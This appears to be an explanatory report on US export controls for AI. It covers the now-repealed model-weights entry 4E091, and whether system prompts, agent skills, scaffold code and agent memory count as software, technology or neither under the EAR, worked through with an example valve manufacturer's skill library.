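# Export controls on AI model weights and the legal status of prompts, skills and agent code

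## Export control basics and the parts of an AI agent

Export controls are government rules that restrict what people and companies may send across a border. In the United States, they apply to goods, services, technology, information and money (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). American controls began with arms sales and spread to commercial products during the Second World War. Their main purpose is still to keep weapons, and the civilian products that help make or improve them, away from hostile states and armed groups.

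Artificial intelligence came under these rules mostly through hardware, specifically the chips used to train and run models. In January 2025 the government also listed the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) of the largest closed models. It never enforced that entry, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it on 19 November 2026, five months after the government had used export controls against two models from the AI company Anthropic. A working AI system also includes written instructions, packaged procedures, program code and stored notes. The 2025 entry did not mention any of these, and the other list controls on AI software cover only niche products, as Cremean notes.

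### Who runs the controls

Three federal departments administer most US export controls and sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs sanctions, which target particular countries, companies and people. The State Department controls weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which list the controlled items in the United States Munitions List. The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses but can also be used for military, terrorist or police purposes or for weapons of mass destruction. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

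The EAR does not cover items that the State Department alone controls, so an exporter has to know early on which department is in charge. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) write in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that almost any transfer of controlled technical data to a foreign person needs government approval under the ITAR, while the EAR has a range of exceptions and often allows exports to allied countries without a licence. Commercial AI products fall mainly under BIS, but the ITAR matters when their content concerns weapons.

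### The order of questions

BIS's *Part 732*, the chapter on procedure, gives exporters 29 steps for working through the EAR in a fixed order. These steps reduce to a few questions.

The first step is to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has authority over it. An item can be a physical commodity, software or technology. BIS's *Part 734* covers every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. It also covers foreign products with more than a set share of controlled US content (10 or 25 percent of the value in most cases, depending on the destination) and certain foreign products that come directly from US technology or software.

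Several things fall outside the EAR, including published information and software and the results of fundamental research. A note in the same chapter adds that information is also outside if it does not meet the EAR's definition of "technology". That note is important for a text file of instructions to a model. An exporter whose item is outside the EAR can usually stop the analysis here, although Americans must still check that they are not helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

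An item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export licence, and BIS warns exporters not to confuse the two. A pencil in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but its owner can post it to Tokyo without a licence. An exporter needs a licence only if a further provision requires one.

The exporter next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. If an entry describes the item, that entry's code is the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items that are subject to the EAR but not described on the list are classified as EAR99. Most products under the EAR are in this class and need no licence in most situations, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)*. Exporters classify their own products and are responsible for their mistakes. They can ask BIS for a classification, but they may not treat the reply as a ruling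 that the item is subject to the EAR. A company that asked BIS to classify its library of prompts could therefore receive a code and still not know whether the regulations applied.

Whether a listed item needs a licence then depends on its destination. BIS publishes a Country Chart with a row for each country and a column for each reason for control. An X in the relevant cell means the export needs a licence. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria have separate, stricter rules.

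Restrictions can also depend on the user and the use, whether or not the item is on the list. BIS groups its restrictions into ten "general prohibitions". The first three depend mostly on the list and the Country Chart. The other seven concern conduct, such as dealing with a person who has lost export privileges, supplying a forbidden end user or end use, or shipping to an embargoed country. Unless BIS specifies otherwise, these seven apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. If a prompt or a skill turns out to be EAR99, these are the rules that could still require a licence.

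The last step is to check for a licence exception, which lets an export proceed when the list and the chart would otherwise require a licence. Exceptions generally do not override the seven conduct prohibitions. An exporter with no exception applies to BIS for a licence, and Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that getting a first one can take a month or more.

Export controls also cover reexports and deemed exports. A reexport is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another. A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS treats as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an American in a Manhattan office who shares AI prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian has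 legally made an export to Canada.

### How to read an ECCN

An ECCN, such as 4E980, has five characters. BIS's *Part 738*, the guide to the list, explains each of them. The first digit gives one of ten categories, from 0 (nuclear and miscellaneous items) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion). Category 4 is computers, and category 5 is telecommunications and information security.

The letter gives the product group. A covers finished equipment and its parts, B covers machines that make or check such equipment, and C covers materials. D covers software and E covers technology, the two groups that matter most for AI.

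The last three digits show why the government controls the item. For example, numbers from 000 to 099 stand for national security, and numbers from 980 to 989 for crime control or short supply. So 4E980 is a technology entry in the computer category with a crime-control number. It covers the know-how for developing, producing or using the equipment in 4A980. Related entries like these are common. Encryption has entries for equipment (5A002), software (5D002) and technology (5E002), and a single company may hold items in all three. BIS classified model weights as technology rather than software, under the former entry 4E091.

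BIS also gives a worked example with an invented entry, 2A000. An exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad, and the entry's national security and anti-terrorism controls both apply to the item. On the Country Chart, Chad has an X in the national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The entry lists two exceptions. The first covers only shipments worth up to $5,000, so the exporter can't use it. The second may be available, but the exporter has to read its conditions before relying on it.

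BIS can control a new, unlisted item by putting it in a temporary series, 0D521 for software or 0E521 for technology, while it decides where the item permanently belongs.

### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps by running commands, reading files and calling other programs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. Many engineers call the harness the scaffold. It handles both code and ordinary text, and different people hold different parts.

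**Weights.** A model's weights are numbers stored in one or more very large files. Training compresses general knowledge and habits of reasoning into them. The developer of a closed model keeps the files on servers it controls, and customers only send text and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the files.

**System prompt.** This is the standing text that the model receives before the user's request. It describes the model's role, its limits and the tools it may use. Often no single file contains it, because the scaffold assembles it at run time from a template, instruction files in the user's project and a list of available skills. The agent's developer usually writes the template, and the user's organisation adds the rest. The boundary between the prompt and program code also changes. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight agents from April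 and July 2026 and found developers moving rules of behaviour out of prompt text and into configuration settings.

A **skill** is a folder that contains instructions for an agent on how to do one kind of task. Anthropic introduced the most widely used format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* on 16 October 2025 and made it an open standard on 18 December. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires the folder to contain a text file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by free-form instructions. An optional field in SKILL.md states the copyright licence, which can be open-source or proprietary. The folder may also hold executable scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or data tables.

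Agents load a skill in stages to save space in the model's working context. At startup, the scaffold puts only each skill's name and description into the system prompt. If a task seems to call for a skill, the model reads all of its SKILL.md file and opens the other files only when it needs them. In Anthropic's example of a skill for PDF documents, SKILL.md holds the core instructions, a second text file explains how to fill in forms, and a Python script extracts form fields. The model can run the script without reading it. The skill's folder therefore contains both prose that a model interprets and a program that a computer executes, and a law that sorts items into software and technology may treat them differently.

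*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) formalizes the same structure as a triple *S* = (*M*, *R*, *C*), where *M* is the main instruction document, *R* the set of supporting resources and *C* the conditions under which an agent should use the skill. The survey describes the content of a skill as know-how about when to act, how to carry out the task, what tends to go wrong and how to tell when the work is finished.

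Skills are easy to copy and share. To install one, an agent or its user copies the folder to the place where that agent looks for them, and a community tool described in *@skills* (2026) does this for 75 agents. Nine of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied read the format, and so does Kimi CLI, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Authors share skills through public sites such as ClawHub and Skills.sh, and *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) draws on about 138,000 SKILL.md files. Companies also keep private skills. The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* reported that administrators of Anthropic's business plans can push a skill to every user in their organisation. If some of those users work abroad, this may send the folder to several countries at once.

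The **scaffold** is ordinary program code that runs the loop in which the model proposes an action, the computer performs it and the result goes back to the model. It also defines the tools, sets which actions need a human's permission and manages any helper agents. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has about 100 lines of code, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million. OpenAI develops Codex in the open, as Google did with Gemini CLI, but Gemini CLI's successor, Antigravity CLI, is closed source. Anthropic has not published the source of Claude Code, and Barbaste and colleagues worked from a copy that had been circulating since March 2026.

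An agent's **stored memory** consists of the records it keeps between steps and between sessions, such as transcripts, user preferences, facts about a project and notes on what worked. These are text files or database entries on the user's machine or the service operator's servers. OpenHands, an open-source agent, writes each event of a session to a separate file. Much of this material has no author in the usual sense, because it builds up as people work. If an engineer uses an agent on a controlled design, details of the design can end up in its memory without anyone deciding to put them there.

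Researchers have not settled how much of an agent's ability lies outside the weights. Zhou, Chai and colleagues argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing what surrounds the model rather than the model itself. Barbaste and colleagues report evidence that points both ways. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software, the 100-line Mini-SWE-Agent scored at least 74 percent in spring 2026, and the far larger OpenHands scored 77.6 percent. The two ran different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scaffold, but it suggests that a capable model needs little code around it to do well on such a test. Barbaste and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a system automatically improved a scaffold that started with a single tool. The gains came from better tools,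 intermediate code and long-term memory, but not from a rewritten system prompt alone. The finished scaffold also worked with other families of models.

That last result is a problem for a control that covers only weights, because a scaffold that improves one model may also improve another, including an open-weight model that a foreign user already has. The January 2025 entry named only weights, so the treatment of a page of instructions, a folder of skills or the code that runs an agent depended on the general provisions of the EAR.

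## The January 2025 control on model weights and its removal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, in a rule that was mostly about chips. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced worldwide licensing for advanced processors and capped the computing power that many countries could import. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply.

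### What the entry covered

Entry 4E091 controlled the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations", except models excluded by two notes. A parameter was any value learned during training, such as a weight or a bias. Operations were the calculations performed in training. They included later rounds such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, but not data collection and curation. BIS also added "model weights" to the EAR's defined terms, but that definition only pointed to 4E091.

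This wording leaves out everything in an agent that a person writes, such as system prompt instructions and the scaffold's Python code, because none of it is a value learned during training. An agent's stored notes come closer to qualifying because the agent bases them on experience, but it writes them while it is working, not while the model is being trained.

BIS used training computation as a proxy for what a model can do. It relied on research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computation perform better. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because the weights of models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would have achieved little. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability if they became available.

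The first note excluded published weights, just as the EAR generally excludes published material. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time. It judged that, for now, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks, and mentioned small research groups and translation companies among those who gained.

The second note let the threshold rise as open models improved. It excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best open model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert closed weights when better ones were free to download.

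The rule's explanatory preamble describes this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compares the number of training operations. A developer with unusually efficient methods could train a model stronger than the best open one with fewer operations and still qualify for the exclusion. The number of operations "needed" also depends on whose methods one assumes, and BIS observed that closed developers were getting more capability from the same computation. Exporters could classify their own models using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a classification.

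Under the first note, people who fine-tuned open models could add private training of up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number in the second note, whichever was higher. Suppose the best open model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and matching it would take the same number. This allowance would then be 2.25 × 10²⁵. If a company added 2 × 10²⁵, its model would total 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold, but the entry would not cover it because the addition was within the allowance. If the company added 3 × 10²⁵, the entry would cover the model.

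### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The formula uses 6 because each parameter is used in about two calculations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the weights. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

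Take a model with 10¹² active parameters, trained on 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶

This model is just over the threshold. If its developer had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the count would have been 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the entry would not have applied. Fine-tuning the model on another trillion tokens would then have brought it over the threshold, to 1.02 × 10²⁶, because the entry counted all the training a model had received.

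Now suppose the developer writes a library of 500 skills, each 5,000 tokens long, and connects the model to it. Reading all 2.5 million tokens once takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, at two per parameter per token. The model performs these operations while in use, and the entry counted only training, so the count stays at 1.02 × 10²⁶. A better scaffold or a longer system prompt would not change it either. The model whose training stopped at 16 trillion tokens would stay below the threshold however much the skills improved its work.

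The result is different if the developer fine-tunes the model on the same 2.5 million tokens. Fine-tuning adds about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, far too few to matter for the threshold, but it puts the know-how into the learned parameters. For the model above the threshold, those parameters needed a licence. The entry therefore treated the same procedures differently depending on whether the developer trained them into the model or wrote them in files stored alongside it.

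### Why BIS chose weights

BIS explained its choice by describing how developers build a model. They first design an architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations, and write it into code. That code produces meaningless output until training sets the weights. Architectures and supporting code are often "either publicly documented or subject to reverse engineering", and BIS thought that reverse engineering them could be much easier than training new weights. Training takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, and the same rule restricted those chips. A hostile state that obtained the code would therefore still lack the weights, and could not easily train its own.

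Releasing a model's weights also carries risks that offering access through a website does not. Developers build in safeguards to stop their models from helping with tasks such as making a biological weapon, and BIS noted that these are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. A thief can also copy the weights and immediately send them anywhere, and nobody can then get them back.

BIS warned that direct access to weights could help attackers build agents capable of advanced cyberattacks, but it treated "ancillary code" as something an adversary might obtain anyway and could not use without the weights. This argument is strong for an adversary without a comparable model, but the experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that it is weaker for one who already has a good open-weight model and lacks only a better scaffold.

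BIS's reasoning justifies leaving out text and code only if they are public or easy to reconstruct. A company's private library of skills, refined over thousands of failed attempts, may be neither. BIS did not discuss such libraries, and Anthropic introduced the skill format nine months after the rule came out.

BIS wrote in the preamble that "AI models are software programs", yet the entry listed the weights as technology, and BIS gave no reason for this. The two can be reconciled if the program is the architecture written as code and the weights are information the program needs in order to work. The classification mattered because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not software in executable form. Showing the weights to a foreign engineer in California therefore became an export, and BIS had to exempt the regular staff of AI companies from the resulting licence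 requirement.

### Licences, the exception and storage

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, citing regional stability, a broad category it also uses for advanced chips. An anti-terrorism control also applied to Iran, North Korea and Syria. The exemption for staff covered deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 favoured places: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries.

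BIS described its policy on licence applications in three different ways. One passage of the preamble promises a presumption of denial for every application. Another, a page later, promises a presumption of approval for the favoured destinations and denial for the rest. The amended regulation applies the presumption of denial to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the favoured group. It gives no presumption for anyone else. The regulation is the binding text, and the difference matters most for companies that operate outside their home country:

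| Recipient of the weights | Preamble, first passage | Preamble, second passage | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French company, data centre in France | Denial | Approval | None stated |
| French company, data centre in Brazil | Denial | Denial | None stated |
| Brazilian company, data centre in France | Denial | Approval | Denial |
| Brazilian company, data centre in Brazil | Denial | Denial | Denial |

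The French company might not have needed to apply for a licence, because BIS created License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only exception available for 4E091. It allowed exports of weights to companies from the favoured group anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A Brazilian company could not use it, even for a data centre in Paris.

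The exception set conditions on storage, which BIS took from its guidelines for approved data centres. The facility had to meet federal security standards equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's programme for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this each year. The server area could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes. The operator had to vet its staff and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. The compliance date for these conditions was 15 January 2026, later than for the rest of the rule.

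Other conditions dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave direct or indirect access to them. If the limit still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be narrow and well defined. A rate of about 63 kilobytes per second is enough to extract a one-terabyte file in six months. That is a low rate for a busy commercial service, so many ordinary interfaces would probably have needed the stricter design.

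The same guidelines required data centres to put weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the highest security category. So BIS recognised that some know-how outside the weights needed protection, but it protected that know-how only as a condition on approved facilities and did not add it to the control list.

BIS said the rule placed no new restrictions on using models through an application or a programming interface. It presented this as an advantage, because people around the world could keep using the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. A customer in Brazil could therefore send prompts to a controlled model, using its own skills and scaffold, without receiving the weights that 4E091 controlled.

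### Models trained abroad

The EAR already covered weights trained in the United States. For weights trained elsewhere, BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule. Such rules extend US jurisdiction to foreign goods made with US technology or equipment. The new rule treated the data centre as a plant and its advanced chips and servers as major components. If those chips and servers were subject to the EAR and fell under one of the listed advanced computing entries, the EAR also covered any 4E091 weights they produced, whatever the destination.

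The rule could apply even if the chips were made outside the United States. A separate rule already covered advanced chips made abroad with US technology, and BIS's new rule extended controls to model weights produced with those chips. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained the model in the example above on advanced Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a company in Egypt. It could not have avoided the licence requirement by fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips or compressing the weights to a lower numerical precision.

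BIS also added a warning for cloud providers. A provider that helped train a 4E091 model for a company from outside the favoured group was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights, even when the customer was a US subsidiary and the training took place in the United States. A provider that ignored the warning risked aiding a violation.

It would be hard to write a similar rule for skills. BIS could regulate foreign weights because nobody could train them without equipment that it already controlled, whereas someone abroad can write a page of instructions on any laptop or on paper.

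### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS said that it would publish a notice of rescission and tell its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, and that a replacement would follow later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from the audit office of Congress, also distinguishes the decision not to enforce the rule from the rescission, which was still only planned. Summaries of this history often mistakenly say that the government rescinded the rule in May 2025, probably because the press release had the word "Rescission" in its title.

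A press release cannot amend a regulation, so 4E091 stayed in the EAR. For the next 18 months, an exporter who sent controlled weights to a Brazilian company without a licence would have broken the rule as written, although BIS had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS could also have changed that policy later. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a formal determination of whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. Her request led to the GAO decision of 12 May 2026.

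BIS made at least one failed attempt at a formal repeal before it succeeded. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it withdrew the rule on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). An official agenda had described that project as rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule. The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the government used export controls against the two Anthropic models. In a mid-year review, Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that BIS now planned a formal rescission by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, but that date passed without one.

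The repeal was part of the rule on remote access to chips that BIS released on 16 November 2026. It took legal effect on 19 November, when the rule was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at volume 91, page 74970 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). BIS wrote in its summary that the new text formalised the rescission announced in May 2025, so people may keep citing the earlier date.

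Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists 4E091 and several licence exceptions among the provisions that BIS removed. The definition of model weights and the foreign direct product rule for weights both worked by reference to 4E091, so neither could have any effect without it. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that manufacture them. The new rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

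BIS did not replace 4E091 with another entry for weights. A company that wants to send a closed model's weights abroad must now determine whether they count as software or technology and whether a more general entry describes them. Companies already had to do this for prompts, skills and agent code.

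## Whether a prompt, a skill or agent code is software, technology or neither

BIS sorts everything under the EAR into commodities, software and technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology, so the regulations can cover a text file or a piece of code only if it is software or technology.

### Software, source code and object code

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines software as a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a "sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. A file saved on a disk is clearly fixed, but some system prompts may not be, because the scaffold that assembles them may never save the text.

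Programs come in two forms. Source code is "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into something equipment can execute. Object code is the executable version that a compiler produces. For example, C code written to close a valve when the pressure gets too high is source code, and the machine instructions compiled from it are object code.

The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, points out that the deemed export rule excludes object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

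### Technology, development, production and use

Technology is information needed to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. It can take any form, including a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine, so an unsaved prompt can qualify. BIS's examples include blueprints, formulae, specifications, manuals and "models". The word "models" has been in the definition since at least 1996, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and has nothing to do with AI.

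"Development" covers every stage before serial production, such as design, research, analysis and the testing of prototypes. "Production" covers stages such as manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance. BIS gives these stages as examples, so information about only one of them can count as technology. For example, a page that explains a single design choice may count as development technology.

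BIS reads "use" much more strictly. The definition joins six activities with "and": operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended changing "and" to "or", so that information about any one activity would be enough. After receiving 311 public comments, BIS rejected the change in a Federal Register (2006) notice and confirmed that all six activities must be present to trigger a licence requirement.

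BIS explained that the definition dates from the Cold War, when the United States and its allies worried that Eastern Bloc engineers would copy Western equipment. Someone who knows how to do all six things may be able to replicate or improve a machine, while someone who can only operate it probably can't. BIS also worried that "or" would force laboratories to get licences for foreign students who only operated equipment. Until then practice had varied, and some companies had read the definition as if it contained "or".

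A control list entry can depart from this reading by naming individual activities. An entry that names only operation and repair covers information about those two activities but not the other four.

The general definition of technology has also changed since 2006, when it covered "specific information" for development, production or use. BIS revised it in a Federal Register (2016) rule that brought several EAR terms closer to those in the ITAR, and the current text lists operation, installation and the other activities separately. An operating manual, or a skill that explains how to run a machine, is therefore technology and subject to the EAR, even where a list entry for "use" technology doesn't control it.

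### How "required" narrows the controls

Information can be technology without being on the control list. Under the General Technology Note in BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*, the list controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. BIS defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance level, characteristic or function.

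BIS illustrates this with a hypothetical product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer with technologies A, B and C can make a version that reaches only 399 MHz. If it adds D and E, it can reach 400. Only D and E are required technology, although the manufacturer needs all five to make the controlled product. Under the note, required technology remains controlled even when it is applied to a lesser product, so D and E stay controlled if the manufacturer later uses them to make a 300 MHz version.

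In a 2014 advisory opinion, *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS confirmed that the note and the definition of "required" apply to every technology entry on the list, including entries that mention neither.

The test covers more technology when an entry has no performance threshold. In BIS's example of an entry for aircraft specially designed for military use, any technology peculiar to making the aircraft "for military use" is "required", however minor. A paragraph in a skill could therefore meet the test even if it looks trivial, while a guide to general engineering would not, even if it is long and valuable.

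The EAR uses both "necessary" and "required", for different purposes, although Mayer Brown contrasts the EAR's "required" with the "necessary" in ECRA's definition of technology. Information counts as technology only if it is "necessary" for some item, and the General Technology Note controls it only if it is "required" for a listed item. A guide to milling metal may be "necessary" for making a listed valve but not "required" for it, because workshops mill uncontrolled valves in the same way.

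### A private library of 200 skills

Suppose an Ohio company makes industrial valves, none of which are on the control list. Its agents use a private library of 200 skills for writing software, answering customers and running the benches that test its valves for leaks. The company wants to send the library and the agents' code to an office in Mexico.

The scaffold is the easiest part to classify. It consists of instructions written in Python, which an interpreter turns into a form a computer can execute, so it is software in the form of source code. Many developers keep their prompt templates inside the code, so a Python file may contain long passages of English. Those passages are distributed with the program, and a company is unlikely to classify them separately unless it moves them into their own files.

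One skill, for checking leak tests, includes a small compiled tool that reads the test bench's data format. The tool is software too, as object code. If the company also puts the tool's source code in the folder, showing the folder to a foreign engineer in Ohio could then be a deemed export.

The same skill's reference document is a 40-page guide to calibrating the bench and interpreting its fault codes. The bench is a commodity and the guide explains how to operate and maintain it, so the guide is technology. Another skill's reference document covers the company's house style, including capital letters and the tone of emails. Nobody needs that to develop, make or run anything. Information that doesn't meet the definition of technology is outside the EAR, so the style guide probably is too.

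The agent also keeps a log of lessons. One entry records that bench 3 reads high until it has been on for ten minutes, which is information about operating an item. Another records that a certain customer wants reports in Spanish, which isn't. BIS's definitions don't depend on who wrote the information, so it doesn't matter that the agent did. The log is awkward to classify because it mixes both kinds of information and changes every day. A classification that was right in January may be wrong by March without anyone having made a decision.

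The remaining file, SKILL.md, contains the English instructions. In the leak-test skill, the instructions are to open the bench's records, ignore readings from the warm-up period, compare the rest with the customer's limit and draft an inspection report. If more than 2 percent of the valves fail, the agent must stop and ask an engineer.

### Whether the instruction file is a program

Read literally, BIS's definition of a program fits this file quite well. SKILL.md is a sequence of instructions for carrying out a process, and it contains a condition. The definition names no programming language and covers instructions that are only convertible into executable form. The model converts them by reading the English and writing commands, which the computer then runs. A compiler also turns text that is convenient for people into something a machine can execute. BIS has not defined "programming system",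 so nothing in the definitions expressly rules out a language model.

The term "part program", from Category 2 of the control list (materials processing), gives this argument some support. A part program is a set of instructions for operations under automatic control, and it can be "prepared as input data" that a computer processes to obtain the machine's own program. BIS therefore already uses the word "program" for some text that a computer must first translate.

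Developers can also move a rule between English and code. The sentence about asking an engineer might be in SKILL.md this month and become a Python condition in the scaffold next month. Barbaste and colleagues found developers moving rules of behaviour out of prompts and into configuration settings. It would be odd if such a move turned technology into software when the agent behaved the same before and after.

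This reading has no obvious limit. Human programmers have always converted specifications into code, and BIS lists specifications, plans, formulae and manuals as forms of technology. If text became a program whenever a capable reader could turn it into code, most of those documents would have become software as soon as models could write programs from them, leaving little distinction between software and technology.

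BIS's narrower definitions also suggest that a program has to be fairly exact. A part program must be in the language and format required to make the operations happen, and encryption source code is defined as a "precise set of operating instructions to a computer". SKILL.md doesn't specify which command opens the records or how long the warm-up lasts. The model fills these gaps from its training and other text in the session, and a different model may fill them differently. Exactness is a matter of degree, though, and a skill written as numbered pseudocode, which the model only has to translate line by line, would have a stronger claim to be a program than a page of general advice.

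Two other passages favour treating prompts as input. In Category 6, which covers sensors, BIS distinguishes between inserting a new program into a device and setting its controls by entering parameters. In the preamble to the January 2025 rule on weights, BIS described the AI model as the program and called what a user enters "data". The preamble is weak evidence, because it isn't a definition and BIS was only giving a simple account of how models work. A user's one-line question also looks more like data than a developer's ten pages of procedure do.

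### Whether it is technology, or outside the regulations

If the file is not a program, it may be technology, as a manual is. The leak-test instructions explain how to operate the bench, just as the 40-page guide does, and the definition of technology doesn't require a human reader. Software is also an item, so a skill that explains how the company designs its databases is information for developing an item. On this reading, a large share of the skills that coding agents use would be technology.

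The word "necessary" probably means that the information is part of what someone has to know to do the work, whether they learn it from the skill or somewhere else. It can hardly mean that the work would be impossible without this particular document, because BIS lists manuals by name and people work without manuals all the time. The skill could therefore contain necessary information even though the company's technicians tested valves for years before anyone wrote it.

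An exporter also has to identify the right item, which in most cases is whatever the skill is about. The skill on test benches helps the AI model do better work, but it isn't technology for using the model, because the model runs without it and it doesn't explain how to run a model. Instructions for dividing the weights among several chips would be a better example of technology for operating a model.

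Some skills aren't about an item. A skill for writing polite reminders to customers who pay late is an example, and the better view is that it is outside the EAR, because no one uses it to develop, produce or operate a commodity, a program or other technology. Someone could argue that a letter is an "article" and that the skill is information for producing it, but that stretches BIS's description of production, which is about manufacture, assembly and inspection. If English instructions were programs, however, the same file would be software and the EAR would cover it.

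The text of the EAR best supports classifying English files by their subject. An instruction file is technology if it explains how to develop, make or run an identifiable item, and is otherwise outside the EAR. On this reading, the leak-test SKILL.md is technology, and the payment reminder is neither technology nor software. Scripts in the same folder as either file, such as the Python script, are software.

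BIS's main statements on these definitions don't settle the matter, because none of them addresses whether a language model can be a "programming system" or whether English can be source code. The 2006 notice dealt with foreign nationals who operate equipment, the 2014 opinion with the reach of the General Technology Note, and the January 2025 preamble with chips and weights.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic doesn't help much either. It treated whole models as controlled items, but Mayer Brown observes that it did not identify any item that the models were necessary or required for. A company that wants certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on its own files, but the reply may take months. The 2014 opinion came more than five months after it was requested in October 2013.

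### The usual result and what would change it

The dispute has little practical effect for most private libraries. No list entry describes the leak-test instructions, so they are EAR99 whether BIS calls them software or technology, and the company can normally send them to its Mexican office without a licence. Whether an item is EAR99 or outside the EAR matters mainly when the recipient or the purpose is restricted.

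| File | Most likely class | Usual result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python scaffold | Software (source code) | EAR99 | The code performs a function that a software entry describes |
| Compiled data reader | Software (object code) | EAR99 | The same |
| SKILL.md for leak tests | Technology | EAR99 | It adds know-how required for a listed item |
| Guide to the test bench | Technology | EAR99 | The bench is a listed item and the guide contains technology required for its "use" |
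| Agent's log of lessons | Partly technology | EAR99 | The agent records details of a controlled design |
| House style guide | Neither | Outside the EAR | It starts to include technical information |

If the company published its files, the rules on publication could also take them outside the EAR.

The subject of a skill usually matters more than its format. Suppose the company accepts an order for valves described in entry 2A226. These are at least 5 millimetres in size, have a bellows seal (a flexible metal sleeve) and are made entirely of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. If the company then writes a skill on designing the bellows so that a valve meets that description, the skill may contain required technology, and the company would have to check whether a technology entry covers the valve.

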